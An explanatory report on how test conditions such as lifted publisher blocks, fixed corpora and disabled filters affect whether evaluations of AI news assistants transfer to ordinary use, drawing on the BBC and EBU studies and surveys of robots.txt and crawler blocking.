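# When evaluators grant AI systems access that normal deployment will not provide

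## What access means in a test of an AI system

The result of a test on an AI system depends partly on which websites, documents and tools the testers let the system use, and how much computing time they give it. Testers often provide *granted access*, which is anything they let a system reach or use that it would lack in ordinary use. *Deployment conditions* are the sources, tools, permissions, compute and safeguards a system has when ordinary users run it. *Transfer* is how far a test result holds under deployment conditions.

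For example, the BBC normally blocks AI assistants, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT that can search the web, from reading its website. In December 2024 it lifted the blocks, asked four assistants 100 questions about the news, requesting that they use BBC News sources where possible, and then restored the blocks. ChatGPT cited the BBC in 70% of its responses and Google's Gemini in 53%, as the BBC reported in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025). The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, later put 100 news queries to the same two assistants without any such arrangement. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the BBC did not appear in any of their answers.

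The blocks may not explain the whole drop. The BBC's prompts asked for BBC sources, while IPPR used randomly generated news queries, and the two publications cover periods more than a year apart. Still, a count of zero for the UK's most popular news outlet is hard to explain by wording. OpenAI also gave the reason itself in a statement in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, saying that it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not allow their content in ChatGPT's responses.

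### From the question to the answer

An assistant that searches the web forms a query, consults a search index, fetches pages, selects sources and then writes an answer. *Retrieval* means finding and fetching documents so that a model can base its answer on them.

Access can fail as early as the query, because the assistant may answer from what its model learned in training instead of running a search. For recent news, that information is likely to be out of date. In the BBC's test, 26% of Gemini's responses and 7% of ChatGPT's gave no sources, and readers of such responses cannot tell whether the assistant searched.

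If the assistant does search, it queries an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a crawler has already visited. A crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages to train a model, build a search index or answer a user's request. Sites that block the crawler are largely missing from search results. OpenAI states in its *Overview of OpenAI Crawlers* that sites which opt out of its search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links.

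The assistant may then request a page live, and the request can fail at several points. OpenAI must check advertisers' pages before it runs their ads, and its guidance for advertisers lists the layers a crawler has to pass: the site's robots.txt file, firewalls and bot protection (which often return the error code 403, "Forbidden"), and human-verification checks such as CAPTCHAs. Rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given time, can also stop a crawler. The same obstacles can block an assistant from a page it needs for an answer. OpenAI warns that protection services sometimes refuse legitimate crawlers by mistake, so a site may block an assistant without its owner intending it.

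After an assistant retrieves pages, it still has to choose among them and write an accurate answer. When the BBC asked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot relied on a single BBC live page from 2022 and presented Nicola Sturgeon as First Minister, though she had since left that office. Perplexity, an AI search assistant, altered a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne, changing "kind, funny and brave soul" to "kind, loving, and brave soul". In the 62 responses that quoted the BBC, reviewers found eight quotations that the assistant had changed or that did not appear in the cited article.

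Both of those errors happened while the BBC's site was open. Lifting a block helps an assistant index and fetch pages, but doesn't change how it chooses sources or writes its answer. OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in robots.txt, but articles that a crawler couldn't read during months of blocking might take longer to appear. A newly opened site would then be less visible to an assistant than one that had always been open.

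### Robots.txt and active blocking

Robots.txt is a public file in which a website sets out what crawlers may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes it as a proposed internet standard. The file consists of groups of rules, each headed by the names of one or more crawlers. A crawler follows the rules in the group under its own name. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which covers every crawler the file does not name. If neither group exists, the crawler may fetch anything.

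Suppose a publisher's file contains one group, which names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallows the whole site. GPTBot has to stay out, but OAI-SearchBot, the company's search crawler, may access the entire site because no group names it or uses an asterisk to cover all other crawlers.

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise site owners who want to control access to use a security measure such as a login. The BBC's robots.txt excludes Perplexity's crawlers, yet Press Gazette reported that the BBC was the most-cited news source on Perplexity in IPPR's data, with 31% of publisher links. The figure doesn't show how the content reached Perplexity, but it does show that an entry in robots.txt is poor evidence that an assistant lacks access.

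Active blocking means refusing a crawler's request at the server or network, regardless of the site's robots.txt file. It has become much easier to switch on. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Cloudflare, an infrastructure company that handles roughly a sixth of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default unless a site opts in to allowing them.

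Blocking a crawler's network addresses can interfere with opting out through robots.txt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises site owners against blocking its crawlers this way, because a crawler that can't reach the site can't read in robots.txt that the owner has opted out. The robots.txt standard makes this worse by letting a crawler treat the site as having no rules when its request for the file returns an error in the 400 range, which includes 403. A firewall that refuses every request still keeps the crawler out, but one that refuses only some could leave the site more open than its owner intended.

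### Three kinds of crawler

AI companies run separate crawlers to collect text for training future models, to build a search index, and to fetch pages when a user asks a question or gives the assistant an address. Google divides things somewhat differently. Google-Extended, its control over Gemini training, is an entry that site owners put in robots.txt, and its *List of Google user-triggered fetchers* covers a range of products, including agents that browse on a user's behalf. The companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to fetches that users request.

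| Company | Training | Search index | User-requested fetch | Does robots.txt govern the user-requested fetch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | Google-Extended (a setting) | Google Search's crawler | Google-Agent and others | Generally no |

Each crawler looks up its own name, so blocking one doesn't block the others. A publisher that excludes only GPTBot keeps its future articles out of OpenAI's training data, but ChatGPT can still cite them. If the publisher excludes only OAI-SearchBot, it disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, but a user who pastes in an article's address may still get a summary, because ChatGPT-User makes that request. Counts of blocking sites can hide these differences. In a factsheet on the end of 2023, Richard Fletcher of the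 Reuters Institute counted a news site as blocking OpenAI if it excluded GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers. Such a count is a much better guide to publishers' attitudes to OpenAI than to whether ChatGPT could read a given page.

Google's products show a limit to this separation. Google-Extended controls whether a site's content is used to train Gemini and to ground it (base its answers on retrieved pages), but it does not affect how the site appears in Google Search, as Search Engine Journal noted. AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, are part of Search. Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was still exploring a way for sites to opt out of those features specifically. This would fit another IPPR finding, that the BBC was absent from Gemini but was a source for 52.5% of the AI Overviews IPPR collected.

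Deployment conditions can also change without any action by the publisher. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that said ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. Publishers that had relied on that wording then had less protection, even though their robots.txt files had not changed. Testers need to decide which crawlers to admit if they open a site, or find out which crawlers it actually refuses, and on what date, if they leave it closed.

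### What testers grant and what they take away

Opening a site to the assistant is the mildest form of granted access, since the assistant still has to find the right page. Testers can go further by supplying a *fixed corpus*, a frozen set of documents that the system searches instead of the live web. The system can still pick the wrong document, but publishers cannot block its access to any of them. Testers can go further still by supplying a *gold document*, which is known in advance to contain what is needed to answer a test question, so the system can skip the search entirely.

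*Web agents*, AI systems that operate websites by clicking, typing and reading pages, need more than documents. Testers often run them on *replica sites*, which are copies or imitations of real websites under the testers' control. Bandara and colleagues describe two well-known examples, WebShop, where agents search for and buy products, and WebArena, which covers online shops, content management and tools for software developers. Testers can leave out the CAPTCHAs and rate limits that an agent would meet on a commercial site. They can also log the agent in beforehand, so it skips the step at which many real sites check for a human.

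Some grants of access don't involve the web. Testers may give a model extra software tools, more attempts at each problem or more computing time than a paying customer gets. *Elicitation* is the general term for the tools, prompts, compute and other help that testers give a model to bring out its best performance. Testers may also switch off safeguards, because a refusal conceals whether the system could have done the task. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK had this problem when it asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. NRK suspected that the subject of abuse had triggered a safety filter, and it could not judge from the reply how well Copilot would have handled one of the biggest news stories in Norway.

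Testers also remove access. If a test's questions and answers are on a public website, the testers may ban that site so that the system cannot look them up, even though an ordinary user's system could visit it. When a test uses a fixed corpus, the system cannot use anything outside it. IPPR switched off all personalization features, which many users presumably leave on. A test can therefore give a system more access than ordinary use in one respect and less in another, so calling the whole test "generous" or "strict" does not establish whether its score is too high or too low.

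### What a system can do and what users will get

A test can measure what a system does when it has access, or what users will get. To measure what the system does with access, testers have to grant it. For example, they can't find out how faithfully ChatGPT summarizes BBC articles if it can't read them. To measure what users will get, testers have to leave the blocks, filters and defaults as users find them.

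In the BBC's test, journalists judged that 15% of ChatGPT's responses had significant issues with how they represented the BBC content used as a source. This figure is a sound measure of what ChatGPT does with BBC journalism when it has it, within the limits of 100 questions and the models of late 2024. It is probably too high as an estimate of how often ChatGPT's users meet distorted BBC reporting, since IPPR found no BBC sources in ChatGPT's answers. Access gave ChatGPT opportunities for error that the block would have removed, although people tend to assume that access makes a system look better.

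The blocks' effect on the overall quality of answers is harder to determine. With the BBC blocked, ChatGPT drew most often on the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI and appeared in 58% of the responses IPPR examined. Whether users get better or worse answers depends on how good the substitutes are for each question, which a test run with the site open cannot measure.

A single study may pursue both questions. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, repeated the BBC's exercise with 22 organizations. According to the EBU and BBC's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), participants with technical blocks removed them while the assistants generated their responses. The EBU and BBC aimed to replicate the default experience of people who use assistants for news, so they chose the free versions with default settings. The test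 therefore matched ordinary use closely in its choice of product but not in the assistants' access to sources, at least for the broadcasters that normally block them.

Evaluators still need to check access when they leave the blocks in place. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on questions drawn from BBC News articles, using each chatbot's own web search. The paper describes the test as a best case for retrieval, because search engines index the BBC prominently and a less visible outlet would plausibly do worse. That reasoning holds for search engines in general but is doubtful for ChatGPT and Gemini, because IPPR had found the BBC absent from the answers of both. The chatbots may well have found the same facts at other outlets, in which case their scores depended on how widely those outlets had covered each story.

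## The broadcasters that lifted their blocks for a test of AI assistants

Public broadcasters have run two large tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Before each test, broadcasters that normally block the assistants lifted their blocks. Journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers in the BBC's test, published in February 2025, and in 45% of the answers in the larger test that the EBU and BBC published that October. Ordinary users get answers from the same assistants with the blocks in place, so how well the two figures apply to ordinary use depends on which errors access to the sites caused, which it prevented, and which it only made visible.

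### The BBC's test of December 2024

The BBC drew its 100 questions from topics that people had searched for on Google over the previous year. It chose events that BBC News had covered and that later news had not overtaken. It preferred explanatory questions, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", to requests for a single figure. The team entered each question in a new chat, along with the request for BBC sources. It collected all the answers on 5 and 6 December 2024, using paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the standard version of Gemini.

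Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers on subjects they knew well, and were often checking how an assistant had used their own articles. They did not know which assistant had written each answer. On each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. In a small check, agreement between reviewers was moderate, so the percentages depend somewhat on who rated the answers.

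Significant issues appeared in 51% of answers, and lesser ones in another 40%. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error. Gemini, for example, wrote that the National Health Service recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping. The service does recommend vaping to help smokers quit, as a BBC article cited elsewhere in the same answer made clear.

The 51% figure covers every answer, including those that used no BBC content. The BBC's result tables cover 323 answers, and 83 of those used none, even though the assistants could access the site and the prompt asked for BBC content. The figure therefore reflects how the assistants handle other sources as well as how they handle BBC journalism.

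### The test by 22 broadcasters

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the second test, which involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 core questions to the same four assistants and asked them to use that broadcaster's own sources where possible. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of questions and 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, technical failures and absent reviewers reduced the total to 2,709.

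The broadcasters generated the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate rating for direct quotes;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims;
- the distinction between opinion and fact;
- editorialization, where an assistant adds a judgement that the cited source does not contain;
- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets a complete answer that does not mislead.

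Each broadcaster's project team then checked every significant issue for evidence. Some broadcasters also asked custom questions about local and national news. Journalists rated 353 answers to these questions, but the main statistics do not include them.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the largest cause, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Confusion of opinion with fact affected 6% of answers, and editorialization affected 6% of those that referred to the broadcaster's content. The rates for each assistant, some of them calculated here from the published counts, differ mainly in sourcing:

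| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts (without quotes) | Direct quotes (share of answers with quotes) | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini did worst overall, at 76%, mostly because its sources were missing, wrong or unverifiable, but it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors outside quotes. Without Gemini, the rate of sourcing problems for the whole test would fall from 31% to 18%.

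The results also depended heavily on the question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have changed the overall rate by many percentage points, even with the same assistants and the same access.

Only the BBC has results from both tests. On its questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The BBC's site was open both times, so access does not explain the fall, but other conditions changed. The second test used free versions of the assistants, which would probably do worse than the paid ones. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant settling the questions earlier, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing when the assistants answered, which assistants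 handle badly. The 14-point drop is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, but it is uncertain how much of it reflects better assistants.

### What the broadcasters changed, and why

The EBU and BBC write that "many" of the participating broadcasters use technical blocks. These broadcasters lifted the blocks for the test and restored them once they had the answers. The test had two other special conditions. The prompts began by asking for a particular broadcaster, such as Lithuanian public radio, which few people do when they ask ChatGPT a question. The organizers also surveyed the broadcasters and kept the 30 questions on which the most participants had published something an assistant could use.

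In all three cases, the reason was that the broadcasters wanted to see what assistants do with their journalism, and an assistant cannot distort an article that it never uses. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, gave Borchardt (2025) a similar explanation of the first test in *Q&A with Peter Archer*, saying that the BBC had opened its site "solely for the purpose of this research".

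This is a good reason if the question is how faithfully an assistant represents a broadcaster. But the EBU and BBC also wanted to measure the overall scale and prevalence of problems in answers about the news, so they tried to match common use. They used the free versions with default settings, added no prompting tricks to improve the answers, and did not pick questions to trip the assistants up. The sources the assistants used were much less typical of ordinary use. About four in five of the rated answers used the broadcaster's content or claimed to, and the prompt and the open sites must both have raised that share.

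The choice of questions partly makes up for this. The core questions concern world news, which thousands of outlets cover. An assistant that can't read Czech Radio's coverage of Donald Trump's tariffs can use another outlet's, so lifting a block probably added little to the information it had on such a story. Blocks should matter much more for local stories, where the blocked broadcaster may be one of the few outlets with full coverage. Those stories were in the custom questions, which the main results exclude. The 20% rate for accuracy may therefore transfer fairly well to questions about world news, but there is little basis for applying it to local news.

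### Whether a short opening gives full access

A broadcaster can lift a block in minutes, and live fetches then work almost immediately. A search index takes longer to update because a national broadcaster has many years of articles for a crawler to visit.

Neither test's report states how long the sites had been unblocked before the first question was asked. The BBC also doesn't list the crawlers it admitted. It mentions removing blocks in robots.txt and in site headers, which are instructions that a server sends with each page. Owen (2025) also reported in Nieman Lab that the BBC had amended its robots.txt for the test. If the BBC used a firewall, it would have had to change that separately.

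Lifting the blocks clearly worked to a large extent, because ChatGPT often cited the BBC during the test but never did in IPPR's later data. Perplexity cited the BBC in every answer during the test, but this is weaker evidence because it also cited the BBC heavily in IPPR's data.

The assistants sometimes picked very old pages when newer ones existed, which suggests that their access was incomplete. In the second test, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. An index that held the BBC's pages from before the blocks but only some of its recent ones would produce errors like this, as would poor ranking of search results. Copilot also gave Rai, the Italian broadcaster, an article from 2014 in answer to a question about NATO, though it is not known whether Rai had ever blocked Copilot. If a lagging index was the cause, some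 of the outdated answers occurred because the blocks had only recently been lifted, and would not have occurred for a site that had always been open.

The broadcasters' data could help to show whether indexes were filling up during the test. If they were, citations of the broadcasters' own articles should have become more common between 24 May and 10 June, and broadcasters that normally block assistants should have had fewer citations than those that don't. The EBU and BBC publish neither comparison and do not name the broadcasters that had blocks. Of the 22, only the BBC's usual practice is clear, from its own earlier report. This is a serious omission, because the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% for one broadcaster to 67% for another, and the EBU and BBC list the technical configuration of websites as a possible reason, along with language, online presence and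 differences between reviewers. Old copies of the broadcasters' robots.txt files could identify some of those with blocks, though not those that relied on a firewall.

A broadcaster that lifts its block also does not control which sources an assistant uses. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Of the 108 sources that Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers, 58% were from Wikipedia. The EBU and BBC suggest that the lawsuit may explain this, but note that its effect on ChatGPT's choice of sources is unknown. If OpenAI does steer ChatGPT away from publishers that are suing it, lifting a block would not return their articles to its answers.

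### What restored blocks would do to each type of error

For three error types, the journalists recorded whether a significant issue involved the broadcaster's own content that the assistant had cited as a source. These counts roughly indicate how many errors depended on access. For editorialization, the journalists assessed only answers that referred to the broadcaster.

| Type of error | Answers with a significant issue | Involving the broadcaster's own content | Likely effect of restored blocks |
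|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 464 | 288 (62%) | Unclear overall; fewer errors about the broadcaster's articles |
| Direct quotes | 128 | 87 (68%) | Fewer misquotations of the broadcaster; rate per quote could rise |
| Opinion as fact | 176 | 107 (61%) | Probably little change overall |
| Editorialization | 141 | All, by definition | Largely unmeasurable |
| Context | 376 | Not recorded | Higher for local stories |
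| Sourcing | 848 | Not recorded | Some kinds higher, some lower |

**Facts.** If the broadcasters restored their blocks, most of the 288 errors involving their content would disappear, but the assistants would then answer from other outlets or from their training, and could make as many mistakes. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis had died, three answers in the test still named him as pope, and an assistant with fewer current articles to read would be more likely to make that mistake. Blocks would also prevent some errors. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the failures that the journalists found, includes an answer in which Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. Copilot had accurately reported a CBC article from 2023, but the article was out of date because Sweden joined in 2024. If CBC's site had been blocked,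 Copilot might have found a newer page elsewhere.

An assistant that can't open a broadcaster's articles has less to quote from, so it would misquote the broadcaster less often. But the quotes it still gives might be less accurate, because it may pick them up second-hand. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau had called Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau's actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought ChatGPT had probably taken the wrong version from other outlets' accounts.

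Blocks would have less effect on opinion and editorialization errors that an assistant can make knowing only the broadcaster's name. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics. SVT called this "deeply troubling" because it had reported other people's criticism of Orbán and had not criticized him itself. Gemini could make the same claim without opening any SVT pages.

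Editorialization is the clearest example of an error that a test with blocks in place could not measure. The 6% rate is a share of the 2,221 answers that used the broadcaster's content or appeared to. With the blocks restored and no request for the broadcaster's sources, there would be fewer such answers, perhaps almost none for some assistants. The broadcaster could then learn from a low count only that the assistant rarely mentioned it, not how fairly the assistant treats its reporting.

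Much of the assistants' trouble with context has little to do with access. Copilot had significant issues with context in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the others, and SVT attributed this to Copilot giving the shortest answers. Blocks could do more harm where few outlets cover a story in depth. In the BBC's first test, Perplexity declined to answer a question about the possible closure of a music venue in Bristol because it could not find information, even though the BBC's site was open. Fewer open sites would presumably make such failures more common.

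**Sourcing.** This is the largest category and the hardest to transfer, because it combines failures that would respond to a block in different ways:

- *Claims of sourcing that nobody can check.* In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to another outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the request for the broadcaster's sources "in form (words) only". If they are right, the prompt produced many of these errors. With the request kept and the blocks restored, the errors would probably increase, since Gemini would have even less to link to. Without the request, as in ordinary use, they would probably decrease.
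- *Answers without links.* Gemini gave no direct source in 42% of its answers. A block could raise this share by leaving fewer pages to cite, but other outlets would usually fill the gap on world news.
- *False statements about what a broadcaster has published.* Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. A block would make this mistake easier, because an assistant that finds no articles can wrongly conclude that none exist. Ordinary users would rarely see it, though, since they seldom ask for a particular broadcaster. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK also reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes said they could not access its content and then listed links to it. With a block in place, the statement about access might simply be true.
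- *Weak substitutes.* Closing good sources would make poor ones more prominent. ChatGPT already relied on a Reddit thread to explain to Georgia's public broadcaster why eastern Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that, according to Czech Radio, the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.

Even with the blocks in place, some misuse of journalism would continue, and no one could count it. CBC pointed out that the assistants drew heavily on Wikipedia, which often draws on public broadcasters, sometimes without clear attribution. RTBF, one of Belgium's public broadcasters, found instead that Perplexity credited it with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies. If RTBF blocked Perplexity, the assistant could find the same agency text elsewhere and give much the same answer, crediting another outlet.

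Together, these effects give no reason to expect the overall rate of 45% to rise or fall much when the blocks return. The request for the broadcaster's own sources may have distorted the figure more than the open sites did, because it plausibly contributed to Gemini's sourcing errors, which make up a large part of the total. But it can't account for all of those errors, because in the BBC's own results from the second test, which used the same request in English, Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues was 47%, compared with 72% overall. The difference must come from something else, such as language or the broadcasters' differing standards.

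### How the 45% has been used since

The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the second test, overstates the result by stating in its headline that this happens "45% of the time". The 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or too little context. Of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including inaccurate quotes. "Of the time" also suggests ordinary use, and the press release doesn't mention the lifted blocks or the request for the broadcasters' own sources.

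The EBU said in the same press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No further round appears to have followed in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call for stronger AI governance at a United Nations event in July, still cited the figures from October 2025. The assistants had changed even before those figures came out. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test and on a basic version of GPT-5 by mid-October 2025.

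For later rounds, the EBU and BBC propose relying less on human reviewers, who sometimes needed several hours for a single answer, and asking questions in more varied and more adversarial ways. They do not propose asking the assistants the same questions with the blocks in place, which would show how much lifting them changed the answers.

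## How much of the web is closed to AI systems in ordinary use

At the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to the Reuters Institute. The rate ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Figures from later surveys range from below 7% to 79%, depending on the sites and crawlers covered.

The share of sites that block search crawlers is the most useful figure for a test that opens blocked sites, because an assistant can rarely cite a page missing from its index. In 2026, about one in five news publishers and one in fifteen popular sites of all kinds used robots.txt to block OpenAI's search crawler. Actual access can be wider, because some programs ignore robots.txt, or narrower, because some sites also block crawlers at the server.

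### Why the surveys give different figures

The highest figures cover large news sites in the UK and US and count any site that blocks at least one of several crawlers. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an analysis of almost 100 such sites by BuzzStream, a digital PR company. BuzzStream found that 79% blocked at least one of six training crawlers, and 71% blocked at least one of four crawlers that AI companies use for search or live fetches.

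The 71% is much higher than the blocking rate for any one assistant. A site counts towards it even if it blocks only Claude-Web, which is not on Anthropic's current list of crawlers. Among the 50 biggest sites, 24 admitted ChatGPT-User and 32 admitted Perplexity-User. About a third of the 50 blocked every crawler in the analysis, and 14% blocked none.

FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers, examined the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. It found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. The 23 publishers that make up the difference apparently want to keep their articles out of OpenAI's training data but still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

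In these 70 files, the share of publishers that restrict AI depends on what counts as a restriction. If any restriction on any AI crawler counts, including a general rule that keeps all crawlers out of a few folders, 66 publishers (94%) restrict AI. If only a full block counts, 57 (81%) block at least one AI crawler, with 56% fully blocking GPTBot and 23% fully blocking OAI-SearchBot. FT Strategies chose the publishers to show a range of practices, so none of these percentages describes the news industry as a whole.

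A broader group of publishers is more open. IPTC, a technical standards body for the news media, publishes live measurements of about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Of these, 38.1% block GPTBot, 24.8% block ChatGPT-User and 20.0% block OAI-SearchBot. Just over half block none of the 63 crawlers that IPTC tracks, while about a quarter block more than 20.

Most of the web is open to AI systems. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, scanned the million most visited sites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot and 6.5% fully blocked ChatGPT-User. Some of this blocking reflects a dislike of crawlers in general, since 4.0% of the sites also blocked Google's search crawler.

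Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that popular sites blocked GPTBot more often, with 25.2% of the top thousand doing so compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The rate also varied by subject, at over 14% for news and politics, 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping. If robots.txt were the only barrier, opening blocked sites would therefore change a test about current affairs much more than a test about product prices, but shops have other ways to block web agents.

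Estimates of how many sites block AI crawlers can depend heavily on how researchers count sites that refuse requests for their robots.txt file. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026, first reported that 25.2% blocked GPTBot and 16.2% blocked OAI-SearchBot. Four days later, AnswerIndex corrected the figures to 16.8% and 6.7%. It had counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler because they refused its request for robots.txt, although the standard lets crawlers treat such sites as having no rules.

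The lower figures correctly count stated rules. But a site that refuses a request for robots.txt may well refuse requests for its articles too, so the higher figures could be closer to the share of sites that an AI crawler can't read.

The rates for OpenAI's three crawlers show how far the type of site and the type of crawler explain the differences:

| Sample | Date | GPTBot (training) | OAI-SearchBot (search) | ChatGPT-User (live fetch) |
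|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 large publishers | July 2026 | 56% | 23% | Not given |
| About 500 publishers | 2026 | 38.1% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 16.8% | 6.7% | Not given |
| Million most visited sites | September 2025 | 10.6% | Not given | 6.5% |

Surveys also disagree about individual sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the Wall Street Journal among the sites that admitted OpenAI's crawlers in September 2025 but blocked others. BuzzStream reported that it blocked every crawler in January 2026, and FT Strategies found it open to OpenAI again in July. The newspaper may have changed its policy twice in ten months, but it's at least as likely that one of the surveys misread the file. A tester who needs to know whether a site is open should check it directly.

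### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that blocks fall unevenly on good and bad sources, which makes the blocks matter more. They took their lists of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources for accuracy and political bias. The 3,369 reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings for both, and Media Bias/Fact Check had labelled them as questionable sources or as promoting conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

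The researchers requested each site's robots.txt file three times, using servers in seven regions of the world, and kept the most permissive valid result. They looked for rules that blocked any of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

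Misinformation sites are also less likely to have a robots.txt file. If sites without one count as open, the rates become 58% and 7%.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has widened. Archived files show that the share of reputable sites with a block rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites with one rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Most of the recent growth came from blocks on crawlers other than OpenAI's. The share of reputable sites blocking OpenAI's GPTBot was 53% in both May 2024 and May 2025, but the share blocking ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, rose from 7% to 42%.

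Reputable sites are more popular on average, and popular sites block more, but Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues concluded that popularity doesn't fully explain why reputable sites block more than misinformation sites. They compared the popularity of the blocking sites in each group, which is weak evidence because only 45 misinformation sites blocked anything. Reputable publishers may also block more because they have more to gain from selling their archives to AI companies.

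#### Active blocking

To measure active blocking, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under a name of their own, then as ClaudeBot, then as Anthropic-AI, another crawler name associated with Anthropic. They changed only the name between requests. They then repeated the request under their own name and dropped any site that no longer answered it normally. If a site answered the researchers but refused ClaudeBot, the name was very probably the reason.

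| Crawler refused | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Across both crawlers, reputable sites appear more closed, but only because they refused Anthropic-AI more often. The two groups of sites were equally likely to refuse ClaudeBot, the name Anthropic's training crawler now uses. Active blocking therefore does little to widen the gap that robots.txt creates for Anthropic.

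Reputable and misinformation sites may refuse crawlers for different reasons. Of the 486 reputable sites that actively blocked both names, 230 also excluded both in robots.txt. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Many misinformation sites may have a host or security service that refuses certain crawlers by default.

The method probably undercounts active blocking, because a site that refuses every unfamiliar program would also have refused the researchers' first request and dropped out of the comparison.

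#### The mix of sources left to a compliant system

Of the study's sites that were online, 3,299 were reputable and 672 were misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17% of the total. About 1,670 of the reputable sites exclude GPTBot in robots.txt, but only about 24 of the misinformation sites do. By a rough calculation from these figures, misinformation sites make up about 28% of the sites GPTBot can still crawl if it obeys robots.txt.

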